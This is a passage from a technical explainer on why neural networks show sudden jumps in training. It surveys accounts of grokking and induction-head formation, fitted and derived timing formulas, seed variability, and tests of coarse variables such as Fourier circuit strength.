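The magnet described earlier loses its magnetisation continuously as it warms towards its critical temperature. Boiling, by contrast, is a first-order transition, meaning that water changes from liquid to vapour without passing through a state halfway between them. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) argue in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* that grokking is also a first-order transition.

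They train networks with weight decay and random noise until the statistics of the weights stop changing. Their order parameter, Φ, describes a single neuron. When the target function is built from known weights, Φ is the overlap between the neuron's weights and those known weights. The probability that a neuron has a given Φ is roughly proportional to exp(−*dS*(Φ)), where *d* is the number of inputs and *S* is a smooth function. Most neurons therefore have values of Φ for which *S* is close to its minimum.

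A large *d* makes the change sharp. Suppose *S* has two low points, one where the neuron ignores the target and one where the neuron matches it. If *d* is 1,000 and the first point is lower by 0.01, the neuron is about 22,000 times as likely to ignore the target as to match it. If the second point is lower by 0.01, the odds reverse. A small, smooth change in *S* can therefore switch almost every neuron from one state to the other.

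The neurons affect one another. When some of them match the target, they reduce the network's error, so there is less benefit if the others match it too. The two low points stay equally low for a while, and the network contains both sorts of neuron, as a sealed container can hold both droplets and vapour. Although each neuron is in one state or the other, the share in the new state can grow gradually.

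For one of their two tasks, the transition depends on a single combination of quantities:

*u* = *n*²σₐ²/(σ⁴*dN*)

For modular addition, a formula locates the transition using a quantity *u*, which depends on the number of training examples *n*, the number of neurons *N*, the noise strength σ², and σₐ², which sets the typical size of the output weights. Doubling the data quadruples *u*, and doubling the number of neurons halves it. In the version of the task described, the transition comes when *u* reaches about 30.2.

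Training time does not appear in *u*. Rubin and colleagues explain an abrupt change between networks trained to completion with different amounts of data, noise or width, but the grokking that Power and colleagues reported happens within a single run. Rubin and colleagues point out that networks often change with training time much as they do with the amount of data, but this observation is not part of their theory. They acknowledge that their main approximation also removes the gap between training and test performance, though they found the same feature changes in experiments with limited data, where the gap was present.

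### Grokking as hidden progress

A third explanation is that the network improves throughout the plateau, but the usual scores don't show it. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to determine whether an odd number of *k* particular bits, out of *n*, were 1, without telling them which bits mattered. Accuracy stayed flat and then jumped.

Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that the networks find the right combination of bits gradually. The average gradient is slightly different for the bits that matter, and training amplifies this difference little by little. Loss and accuracy hardly respond until the difference is large. Random search would instead try combinations until it found the right one, out of 19,600 when three of 50 bits matter. The length of the plateau can't rule out random search, because both processes need a number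 of steps that grows roughly as *n* to a power set by *k*.

A network halfway along the plateau should need less further training than a new one if training has been making hidden progress, but not if training is a random search. A forked run of the kind Barez and colleagues recommend could test this for any jump.

In the parity task, the loss also plateaus, so the parity result does not by itself explain grokking. But Nanda and colleagues found hidden progress in an addition network that had already fitted its training data. Its Fourier circuit grew for thousands of epochs before the test score improved.

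### Which experiments separate the accounts

| Account | What happens on the plateau | What should move or remove the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy to rich | The network relies on its starting features, which barely change | A smaller output multiplier |
| First-order transition | Most neurons ignore the target, because that state is still more probable | More data, less noise or fewer neurons |
| Hidden progress | Useful features grow but are too weak to affect the score | A head start for those features |

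The lazy-training and hidden-progress accounts could both apply to the same training run. In strictly lazy training, features don't develop, so a measure of the final mechanism should stay flat at first. If progress is hidden but continuous, the measure should move from the start. Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss (Step 2) was flat at first and then fell, as you would expect if a lazy fit came first and hidden progress followed.

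Explanations of grokking conflict more clearly over the size of the weights. In several earlier explanations, grokking happens because weight decay shrinks the weights, which gradually favours a more economical solution. But Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it still grokked while the total size of its weights increased. So grokking doesn't always require the weights to shrink. Weight decay may still matter where it is used, since *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* cites earlier work in which the transition came much later and was less sharp without it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal role of weight size is still unclear.

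Varying the output multiplier also helps to distinguish the lazy account from an explanation based on data alone. With the same training set, a network groks at one multiplier setting and generalises without delay at another. A threshold in the amount of data may determine whether the network can generalise, but it can't explain that difference in delay.

Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, tested the lazy account by changing how the network trains. In the lazy regime, ordinary gradient descent learns each pattern at a rate proportional to a number λ, which is set by the starting features. Their method changes the rate to λ/(μ + λ), where μ is a small constant. If two patterns have λ of 100 and 0.01, ordinary gradient descent learns the first 10,000 times faster than the second. With μ at 0.01, their method learns the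 first only about twice as fast.

If grokking is slow because the network has to work through the lazy regime first, this method should shorten the delay. It did so on modular addition, the squared-direction task and handwritten digits. The delay also became almost independent of the output multiplier, which had controlled it under ordinary training. The total size of the weights could rise, fall or stay the same while the network generalised, depending on the training method.

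But the networks often failed to generalise fully. A transformer trained this way on modular arithmetic began to improve sooner but stalled at 45 per cent accuracy on unseen examples, while one trained with a standard method reached 100 per cent. Switching to a standard method partway through restored full generalisation. So leaving the lazy regime sooner removes much of the delay but does not produce the right features. Jiang and colleagues also note that their results fit a rival explanation, in which the training examples over-represent simple patterns that don't help with the test examples. Both explanations predict that learning patterns at more equal rates will help.

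Researchers could use the same experiment to test the first-order account of Rubin and colleagues. They would vary the amount of data in small steps, train each network until its statistics settle, and plot each neuron's overlap with the target. Two separate clusters would support the account, while a single cluster that moved gradually would count against it. Physicists would also look for hysteresis, in which the change happens at a different point depending on the direction of approach. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid below the temperature at which ice melts.

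### When "phase transition" is more than a label

Anyone who calls a jump a phase transition should name an order parameter, a control parameter, and a limit in which the change would become perfectly sharp.

Rubin and colleagues meet this standard. They have Φ and *u*, and they say how the number of inputs, neurons and examples must grow together for their description to become exact. This justifies claiming a phase transition in the amount of data, noise or width. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* goes beyond their result when it describes the two states as exchanging stability "as regularization strength or training time increases". It also calls its vocabulary statistics order parameters. They do change abruptly, but without a limit, the term only renames the abruptness. The researchers could strengthen the case by training increasingly large models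 and checking whether the change gets sharper relative to the time before it.

The product model has a sharp limit of a different kind. If two parts start at a tenth of their former strength, the plateau lasts about 2.3 time units longer, but the rise takes no longer than before. As the starting strength approaches zero, so does the rise's share of the total time. Longer prompts have the same effect in Muşat and colleagues' equations, because the wait grows roughly as *N*² while the time the loss takes to drop grows much more slowly. Both changes can fairly be called sharp transitions in time, since the system moves quickly from one place to another. Unlike a magnet, it does not settle into a different state on each side of a critical value.

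The term "phase transition" fits the change from lazy to rich training less well. Kumar and colleagues do identify good coarse variables, since the mean and covariance of the neurons' weights completely determine the test loss in their simplest network. There is also an exact limit in which training becomes perfectly lazy, reached when the output multiplier is infinitely large. But as they adjusted the multiplier, the delay changed continuously, with no critical value. Physicists would usually call this a crossover. Kumar and colleagues call it a "transition", but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* describes it as a phase transition. When Barak and colleagues use the term to summarize their parity results, they are referring to the shape of the training curves, and their explanation is gradual amplification.

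### What theories of training could add to circuit studies

A circuit diagram doesn't show rates of change. Simon and colleagues argue that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is now taking shape. Such a theory could supply those rates. It would describe how a few coarse quantities change during training, given the architecture, data, loss and update rule, and it would make numerical predictions that experiments could disprove. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

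Simon and colleagues think a theory of training could help people who study circuits in two ways. It could make their assumptions testable, such as the assumption that a mechanism occupies only a small part of a network. It could also explain why mechanisms form at all. They hope the theory will help interpretability researchers understand structures through the process that produced them, as evolution does for biologists.

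The work on induction heads is a good example of combining circuit analysis with theory. Researchers found the circuit in language models, and theorists then looked for the equations that govern its formation. The circuit gave Muşat and colleagues their main reason to single out their three numbers, and the equations were needed to explain why the third develops only after the other two.

Simon and colleagues also defend the use of infinite limits, which matters for anyone who wants to call a jump a phase transition. Many theorists believe that real networks roughly approximate infinitely wide and deep ones, as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid of points. If they are right, we could learn something about a steep change in a real network by studying the sharp change in the infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this belief the discretization hypothesis and say that nobody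 has yet made it precise or proved it.

The programme is much further from explaining jumps in large models. Of its two best-understood kinds of model, networks without nonlinear neurons can show plateaus and sudden drops but compute only very simple functions, while lazy networks can compute complicated functions but never learn features. Simon and colleagues know of some solvable models that avoid both restrictions, but each covers a special case, and no general framework connects them. To derive how induction heads form in a language model, theorists would also need a mathematical description of the relevant structure in ordinary text, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem.

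## Step 5: Explain when the jump comes and what moves it

A formula for the timing of a jump explains that timing only if researchers derive it from what training does to the mechanism. A formula can fit past training runs, or predict runs that weren't used to fit it, without explaining why the jump comes when it does.

For induction heads, a fitted formula also predicts new runs fairly well. For grokking, researchers have derived several formulas, but most are for models much simpler than the networks people want to understand.

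### A formula for when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights on web text. They varied the batch size *B*, which is the number of passages the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size *C*, which is the number of tokens in a passage. They also analysed six Pythia models with up to 7 billion weights, making 35 models in all. To date the induction heads, they fitted three joined straight lines to the highest prefix-matching score and took the first corner. This is the start of the rise, not the end. Their formula is:

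updates until induction heads form = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62)

With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens, before the heads form. Raising the batch size to 512 reduces the number of updates to about 780, but each update covers 32 times as much text, so the total rises to 407 million tokens.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both numbers include the factor *B* × *C*, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models and used it to predict the number of updates for the other seven. Across five such tests with different groups of seven, the formula accounted for 77 to 93 per cent of the variation. The formula therefore predicts new runs, at least when their settings resemble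 those of the runs used to fit it.

They trained three seeds at each of six settings, which shows where the formula goes wrong:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates from the formula | Updates measured (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

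According to the formula, increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 should save 35 per cent of the updates, but it saved about 11 per cent. Increasing the batch from 128 to 512 should save 40 per cent, but saved about 16 per cent. Both benefits seem to run out as context and batch size grow, which a formula with fixed exponents cannot represent. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that beyond a certain batch size, more text hardly improves the accuracy of each update.

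The exponents 0.37 and 0.62 come from a regression. To derive them, a theorist would have to start from the equations for the two heads and work out how much faster their weights grow when an update covers more text.

Repetition is a likely factor, since an induction head is only useful if pairs of tokens recur. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair, keeping batch and context size fixed. More repetition made the heads stronger and made them form faster once they had started forming, but it had no significant effect on when they started. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't affect the start time, because the correlation between the two was −0.64 across only a few settings.

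They then trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "A B C D E F A B E F", four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four have the same successor as before, so the reliability is 0.5. Strong induction heads formed only above a boundary:

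reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

At a frequency of 0.9, a reliability of 0.16 is enough for the heads to form. Reliability has to be 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. This boundary predicts only whether the heads form and doesn't predict when.

### Whether the formula conflicts with other results

In Muşat and colleagues' equations, doubling a long prompt roughly quadruples the wait before the jump. In the fitted formula, doubling the context multiplies the number of updates by 0.65. The two results differ less if the wait is measured in tokens, because doubling the context in the fitted formula then makes the wait 1.3 times as long.

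A longer context also has different effects in the two set-ups. In the theoretical task, each prompt has one question, at the end, so extra pairs are only distractors. Each step also uses the average over all possible prompts, so more text cannot make an update more accurate. In ordinary text, the model has to predict every token, so a longer passage supplies more predictions and more repeated pairs, as well as more distractors. Aoyama and colleagues think the extra predictions and repeated pairs outweigh the distractors in most of their runs. In some runs with very long contexts, the heads seemed to form later again. The distractors could explain this, but the cause is unclear.

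Researchers could separate these effects by doubling the context and halving the batch, which keeps the amount of text per update the same. The fitted formula still gives 16 per cent fewer updates before the jump, perhaps because longer passages contain more repeats. If researchers also kept the number of repeated pairs constant, the main remaining change would be the extra distractors, which should delay the jump.

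The evidence on model size is also mixed. Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of size on timing, but within their margin of error, a model ten times larger could need anywhere from 26 per cent fewer updates to 33 per cent more. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) likewise reports that five Pythia models changed at the same token count. But in Baherwani and colleagues' runs, larger models tended to acquire the tested abilities earlier.

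These results may not conflict, because the dates refer to different events. Aoyama and colleagues date the start of the rise in a head's attention. Baherwani and colleagues use a stricter test, the first checkpoint at which a model gives the right answer. A small and a large model could start forming induction heads at the same step, and the large one could still give the right answer first. Calculating both dates for the same runs would show whether the results conflict.

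### Whether particular training examples set off the jump

The timing of a jump might depend on when the model encounters some unusually instructive text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this on Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They estimated how much each training example in a stretch of training around the jump contributed to a head's induction behaviour, then retrained the models with the data changed.

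Removing the most influential examples, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed the formation of induction heads or temporarily weakened them. Repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples made almost no difference. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, as you would expect from the results on repeated pairs. They included XML, LaTeX, database entries and strings of gibberish like "AczgAczgAczg".

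However, the influential examples were spread evenly over the training steps, with no cluster at the jump. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were forming, with influential examples from earlier or later steps. These worked better than random replacements, whichever steps they came from. The heads still developed when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the examples in that window. No special batch sets off the transition, and the influential text mostly changes how fast the heads form.

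Chen and colleagues conclude that the evidence for induction accumulates steadily and that the transition happens once the number of training tokens reaches a threshold. Steady accumulation fits their experiments well, but the token threshold can't be right as a general rule, because in the fitted formula the number of tokens at the transition differs ninefold between a batch of 16 and a batch of 512. The accumulated evidence therefore can't be measured by the amount of text alone. Ignoring 95 per cent of the examples is roughly like using a batch 20 times smaller, which by the same formula should only triple the number of updates needed to reach the transition.

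### How the amount of data affects grokking

Later work supports Power and colleagues' finding that more data shortens the delay. In *Less is More* (2025), networks learning addition modulo 197 generalised in the time allowed when trained on more than 20 per cent of the table, but not when trained on 10 or 15 per cent. *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) cites earlier work in which the time to grok fell exponentially as the training set grew.

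Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*. They call a circuit efficient if it gives confident answers using small weights. When the training set grows, a memorising circuit has more facts to store, so it needs larger weights to stay equally confident. A circuit that adds can handle the new examples without larger weights. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient, and above it weight decay favours the circuit that adds. The network generalises late because this circuit forms more slowly.

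Varma and colleagues used this theory to predict two behaviours that nobody had reported, and experiments confirmed both. A network that has grokked should go back to memorising and lose its test accuracy if it is trained further on a dataset well below the critical size. A network trained on a dataset near the critical size should generalise late and only partly. They also predicted, correctly, that the strength of weight decay would not change the critical size, since weight decay penalises both circuits.

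These predictions come from a claim about the mechanism, so they are better evidence than a curve fitted to delays. But they mostly concern whether a network generalises. The theory predicts that more data will shorten the delay, but it doesn't predict how many steps the delay will last.

### Timing grokking by the size of the weights

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, do give a number of steps. They assume that once a network has memorised its training data, the loss hardly pushes on the weights any more, so weight decay shrinks them by a fixed percentage at each step. If the memorising solution has large weights and the general one has small weights, the delay is the time it takes to shrink from one size to the other:

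delay ≈ (1/γ) × ln(*V*₁/*V*₂)

*V*₁ is the sum of the squared weights when the network has memorised, *V*₂ is the sum when it generalises, and γ is the fraction by which the sum shrinks at each step. If γ is 0.0014 and the sum has to fall to a sixth of its size, the delay is about 1,280 steps. Since γ should be proportional to both the weight decay and the learning rate, doubling either should halve the delay.

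The paper reports 293 training runs, most of them on modular addition. Some of the results support the formula well:

- Between weight decays of 0.1 and 1, the time to generalise was close to a straight-line function of 1/(weight decay).
- As the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the weights had less far to shrink, and the average delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585.
- On a parity task, the weights were larger at the end than when the network had memorised, and in all 15 runs there was no delay.

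Other results fit the formula badly. Cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should have made generalisation take about ten times as long, but it took 57 times as long. The formula also fails to predict how the delay varies between seeds. The paper lists the actual delay and the formula's delay for ten runs with the same settings, and the correlation between them is about zero.

Truong and colleagues turned the formula into a forecast that is available as soon as a network has memorised its data. Its average error over 60 seeds was 34.6 per cent. For the ten runs just mentioned, guessing the average delay of 1,000 steps every time would have given an error of only 12 per cent. Such a forecast is therefore mainly useful in new settings, where no average is available.

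The derivation also has problems. It treats the network as nearly linear in its weights, which is the lazy regime described in Step 4. Features hardly change in that regime, but grokking on this task consists largely of new Fourier features forming. The paper's sufficient condition for this approximation calls for a width much greater than 2,000, but the experiments used 128.

The measured shrinkage is also inconsistent with the assumption that the loss no longer affects the weights. With the paper's main settings, weight decay alone would shrink each weight by 0.1 per cent a step, and the sum of squares by about 0.2 per cent. The sum of squares actually shrank by 0.14 per cent a step. Truong and colleagues compare this with 0.1 and conclude that the optimiser speeds up the shrinkage. The right comparison is with 0.2, so something was slowing the shrinkage, and the loss is the obvious candidate.

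### Independent tests of the weight-size account

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, varied weight decay for reasons of their own, so their results are a useful check. In simple networks without attention, the delay was very close to inversely proportional to weight decay:

| Weight decay | Average delay in steps | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 220,000 | 22 |
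| 0.0005 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 25,333 | 25 |

At 0.002, the networks could not memorise the training data at all. Transformers showed no such pattern. The delay fell from about 203,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.1 to 35,000 at 0.5, rose to 65,000 at 2, and fell again to 24,000 at 5. Each setting had only three seeds, and the delay varied a lot between them, so the noise could be hiding an inverse law.

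Another comparison in the same study is harder to reconcile with the formula. Two networks with the same weight decay and learning rate differed only in their activation function. Their weights started at the same size and had shrunk to nearly the same size when the networks generalised, but one network took 54,000 steps to generalise and the other took 180,000. Each network was trained only once, but the result suggests that weight decay and learning rate alone do not determine how fast the weights shrink.

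The most direct test is to control the size of the weights. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes experiments that held it fixed throughout training. The networks grokked at every size the researchers chose, but the time this took grew exponentially with the size. So the size of the weights causally affects the timing, but the weights don't have to become small before the network can generalise, contrary to the simplest reading of the delay formula.

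*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) shows how to test a formula of this type as a prediction. It takes the formula's constants from ten runs at one setting and tests the formula on 46 runs at 14 other settings, including other moduli and another architecture. One version of the formula needs only those constants and the size of the weights early in training. The other also needs the size of the weights after grokking, so it can't be used to predict the delay in advance.

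### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, including Kumar and colleagues' counterexample in Step 4, so weight decay can't be what drives the delay in every case. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbay and colleagues, 2025) explains why networks without weight decay often get stuck. After memorising, a network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its outputs. Eventually the score for the right answer is so much larger than the others that rounding removes them from the calculation. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so learning stops.

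Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that turns scores into probabilities with one that avoids this rounding error, and the networks grokked without weight decay. When they instead removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights, the networks generalised with little delay. On this account, weight decay helps partly by keeping the outputs small enough for training to continue.

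Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, derive the length of the delay in a model where weight decay isn't needed. Each example has one core feature, which always gives the right label but is very faint, and many nuisance features, which are random. With nearly as many nuisance features as examples, the model can quickly fit most training labels by using chance patterns in the nuisance features. The core feature's contribution θ is a product of two weights, so it grows like the product in Step 4. Without weight decay:

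dθ/d*t* ≈ 2ερθ(1 − θ)

Here ε is the strength of the core feature, and ρ is the number of examples minus the number of nuisance features, divided by the number of examples. With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and an ε of 0.01, ρ is 0.1. For the model to classify 95 per cent of new examples correctly, θ has to reach about 0.83. If θ starts at 0.001, this takes about 4,250 time units. Doubling ε halves the time, and starting θ ten times lower adds about 1,150 units.

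Weight decay makes the delay longer in this model because it shrinks the two weights that have to grow. A weight decay of 0.0001 raises the delay from 4,250 to about 5,170, and above roughly 0.00017 the model never reaches 95 per cent. In general, weight decay should speed up the jump when the slow step is losing a memorised solution, but it can delay the jump when the slow step is growing a useful feature.

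Simulations with finite training sets agree with this derivation. But the core feature is present from the start, whereas a network learning modular addition has to build its features. Gning and Dohmatob list feature learning as the next thing to add.

Other derived results have the same limitation. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in linear regression with weight decay. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) proves a minimum delay for a linear classifier trained without weight decay. In this model, the examples nearest the boundary between the two classes can pull the boundary off-centre if most of them belong to one class. The resulting error shrinks only as the weights grow, and the weights grow as the logarithm of time. Late in training, halving the error therefore requires roughly squaring the number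 of steps. A long delay now has at least three derived explanations, and a graph of the delay doesn't show which one is responsible.

### What an explanation can offer when seeds differ

Manir and Rupa trained five two-layer networks that differed only in their seed. Four had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised after 400,000. The average of the four is 72,000, which is far from all of them and leaves out the fifth. The median is more informative, and is 32,000 if you count the unfinished run as the longest.

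Induction heads are much more regular. In the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues repeated, the typical variation between seeds was about 2 to 16 per cent, though each setting had only three seeds.

Networks trained from different seeds can go through much the same stages at different speeds. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), five networks went through nearly the same sequence of internal states on the way to grokking, but the slowest took 2.9 times as many steps as the fastest. The same account of the mechanism could be right for all five, even though no single prediction of when the jump comes would fit them all.

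An explanation can still include the distribution of when the jump comes and what shifts that distribution. Physicists can explain why one isotope has a longer half-life than another, even though they cannot predict when a particular atom will decay. For a jump, the distribution should include the share of runs that never succeed, since Step 1 showed that this share can change with model size while successful runs look much the same.

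Gning and Dohmatob's model shows how someone might derive such a distribution. The delay depends on the logarithm of the core feature's starting strength, so knowing how that strength varies between seeds is enough to calculate how the delay will vary. With the numbers above, a hundredfold difference in starting strength changes the delay by about 2,300 time units. Researchers could check whether something similar holds in a real network by measuring the strength of the future circuit at the start of each run.

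It would also help to know whether the timing of the jump is settled early or depends on chance later in training. Researchers could test this by forking several runs from one checkpoint on the plateau and giving each the data in a different order. If all the runs jump at about the same step, something in the checkpoint already determines the timing, and it should be possible to find and measure it. If the timing varies as much as it does between separate seeds, most of the variation comes from chance after the checkpoint, and the best possible prediction at that point is a distribution of jump times.

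*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* pursues the first possibility by forecasting each seed separately. Aoyama and colleagues' formula cannot do this, because it predicts the same jump time for every seed trained with the same settings. Even an accurate forecast would not explain the jump until researchers changed the quantity it was based on and found that the jump moved as expected.

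## Step 6: Show which details do not matter, and why

A complete explanation shows which details could have been different without changing the jump, and why. For example, two networks trained on modular addition from different seeds end up with different weights, yet both can grok.

Within one network, this means finding a few coarse variables that screen off the weights, so that once you know these variables, also knowing every weight would not improve your prediction of what happens next. Across networks, it means showing that the same jump occurs despite their differences, and explaining why. Researchers often stop when they have found the same circuit in several networks, but they still need to explain why it recurs, just as physicists still had to explain why Guggenheim's eight fluids fell on one curve.

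### Candidate coarse variables

For modular addition, the best candidate is the strength of the Fourier circuit. One way to measure it is Fourier concentration, the share of a network's activity that falls on a few frequencies. The ablations in Step 2 show that the finished network depends on those frequencies, so this variable is not merely correlated with the ability.

The strength of the general solution doesn't determine test accuracy by itself. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extracted simplified models from networks at an early checkpoint, when the networks still failed the test. At all seven moduli tried, the simplified models were much more accurate than the networks they came from. The weights therefore already contained a useful pattern, but something else in them, probably the memorised solution, stopped it from working. If so, a coarse description of grokking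 needs at least two variables, one for the strength of each solution.

The local learning coefficient requires no knowledge of the circuit. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same output. Around the current weights is a region of settings whose loss is higher by at most a small amount ε. The coefficient measures how fast this region shrinks as ε does. If the loss is *w*², making ε 100 times smaller makes the region 10 times narrower, and the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the region gets only about 3.2 times narrower, and the coefficient is 1/4. A low coefficient means the weights can change a lot with little effect on the loss.

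In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked this coefficient while training a small language model. It changed in distinct periods, which coincided with changes in the model's internal structure and behaviour. This is evidence that the coefficient and the model change together, but not that the coefficient determines when the model changes.

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, used another general measure, O-information. It compares two ways in which neurons can share information. If three neurons always copy one another, they are redundant, because any one of them tells you what the others are doing. Now suppose that two neurons are random bits, and a third is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No neuron reveals anything about any other by itself, but any two determine the third. This is synergy.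 For *n* neurons:

O-information = (*n* − 2) × *H*(all) + the sum over neurons of [*H*(that neuron) − *H*(all the others)]

*H* is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The three copies have 1 bit of entropy whether taken together, individually or in pairs, so their O-information is 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. The synergistic neurons have 2 bits together, 1 bit each and 2 bits per pair, so theirs is 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.

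Clauw and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 97, sorted each network's 250 neurons into 10 clusters, and searched for the most synergistic combination of clusters. When they varied weight decay, the networks that later grokked had an early peak in synergy, while those with too much weight decay to grok had less synergy. Synergy might therefore help predict whether a network will grok. But very strong weight decay could have prevented both synergy and generalisation, without either affecting the other.

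Clauw and colleagues also trained the most synergistic neurons alone, with all other neurons set to zero. In one setting, this smaller network grokked in fewer epochs than the full one. But the other neurons did not do much worse when trained alone, and Clauw and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary.

Measures of causal emergence compare a coarse variable with its parts. For example, you might predict a flock's future direction better from its centre than from any individual bird. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) uses Ψ, which is the information a coarse variable carries about its own next state, minus the sum of the information each neuron carries about the coarse variable's next state. The paper's network learned to predict time series, using a fixed, random set of interconnected neurons and a small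 trained layer that summarised their activity.

Ψ fell early in training and then rose, and networks with a higher Ψ generalised better. Rajpal and Goodman link the turning point to grokking. But the prediction error fell steadily throughout, so it isn't clear that there was a jump to explain.

### How to test for screening off

An investigator could apply the screening-off test described earlier to a network that is still training:

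1. Save a checkpoint on the plateau and measure the coarse variables.
2. Make some matched copies. Change their weights at random, then adjust them until the coarse variables return to their original values.
3. Make some shifted copies, in which the coarse variables differ from the original by a known amount.
4. Continue training every copy on the same data in the same order, and record when each one jumps.

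If the matched copies all jump at about the same time, and the shifted copies jump earlier or later as the explanation predicts, then the other details have little effect on the timing once the coarse variables are fixed, at least for changes of that size. If the matched copies jump at very different times, the description leaves out something important.

The changes to the matched copies must alter what the network computes. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes many weights but no outputs, so an unchanged jump would prove nothing. The investigator also needs unaltered copies trained on the data in different orders, to see how much the jump's timing varies by chance.

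None of the work on these four measures includes this test. Muşat and colleagues ran a similar test for induction heads, but only in a simplified network. They froze 16 of their 19 numbers and got almost the same training curves.

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, tested a related property. They trained their network with 100 combinations of fixed settings, such as how strongly its neurons responded to input, and measured how much the quality of the learned summary revealed about the settings. Their score is 0 if the summary's quality reveals as much as the neurons' activity does, and 1 if it reveals nothing.

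The score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 during training. Half of that rise came within about 8 epochs, whereas Ψ took about 40 epochs to make half of its own. Ψ was negative throughout because it counts information several times when many of the 500 neurons share it, so only its changes are meaningful.

When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the prediction targets, the insensitivity score still rose to about 0.85, so much of the insensitivity did not come from learning the task. The experiment also shows that the coarse variable barely depends on the details, but not that it screens them off.

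### When to trust a coarse variable

A variable can pass many tests and still be a proxy. Freeborn (2026), in *Certifying Learned Variables*, gives the example of an image classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies by detecting snow. It works on wolves photographed in snow but fails on a wolf photographed indoors. An effective variable keeps its relationship to the outcome under every change that should be irrelevant.

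Freeborn calls a variable certified when researchers have good grounds for believing it has this property. They must decide which changes should be irrelevant without looking at where the variable has succeeded. Otherwise, whenever it failed, they could declare that the change was relevant after all.

Freeborn compares two variables found by machine learning. One is Kadanoff's block description of a model magnet, which a neural network rediscovered. The renormalization group specifies which changes to the magnet don't matter, so Freeborn considers this variable certified. The other is softness, a number calculated from the arrangement of a particle's neighbours in a liquid that is turning into glass. In simulations, about 90 per cent of particles on the verge of moving had positive softness. But physicists have no agreed theory of which materials and conditions this should hold for, so softness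 remains uncertified, though it may still be an effective variable.

Freeborn doesn't apply this standard to the insides of neural networks, but it is easy to apply there. The strength of the Fourier circuit meets it fairly well. Researchers know what it measures, and they can check the algorithm's implication that it should matter for any seed or modulus. O-information, Ψ and the local learning coefficient are more like softness. Before relying on one of them, researchers should write down which changes of task, architecture and training method should not affect its relationship to the jump, and then try those changes.

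### What varies between networks that add

Nanda and colleagues' networks add by adding angles, an algorithm that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the clock. In networks with fixed attention, Zhong and colleagues found a different algorithm, which they call the pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and works out the answer from the direction of that midpoint. (This is the averaging circuit that Yip and colleagues later analysed.)

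The pizza algorithm is unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The algorithm's score for each answer is the cosine from Step 2 multiplied by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|, which is 0 for numbers exactly opposite each other. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

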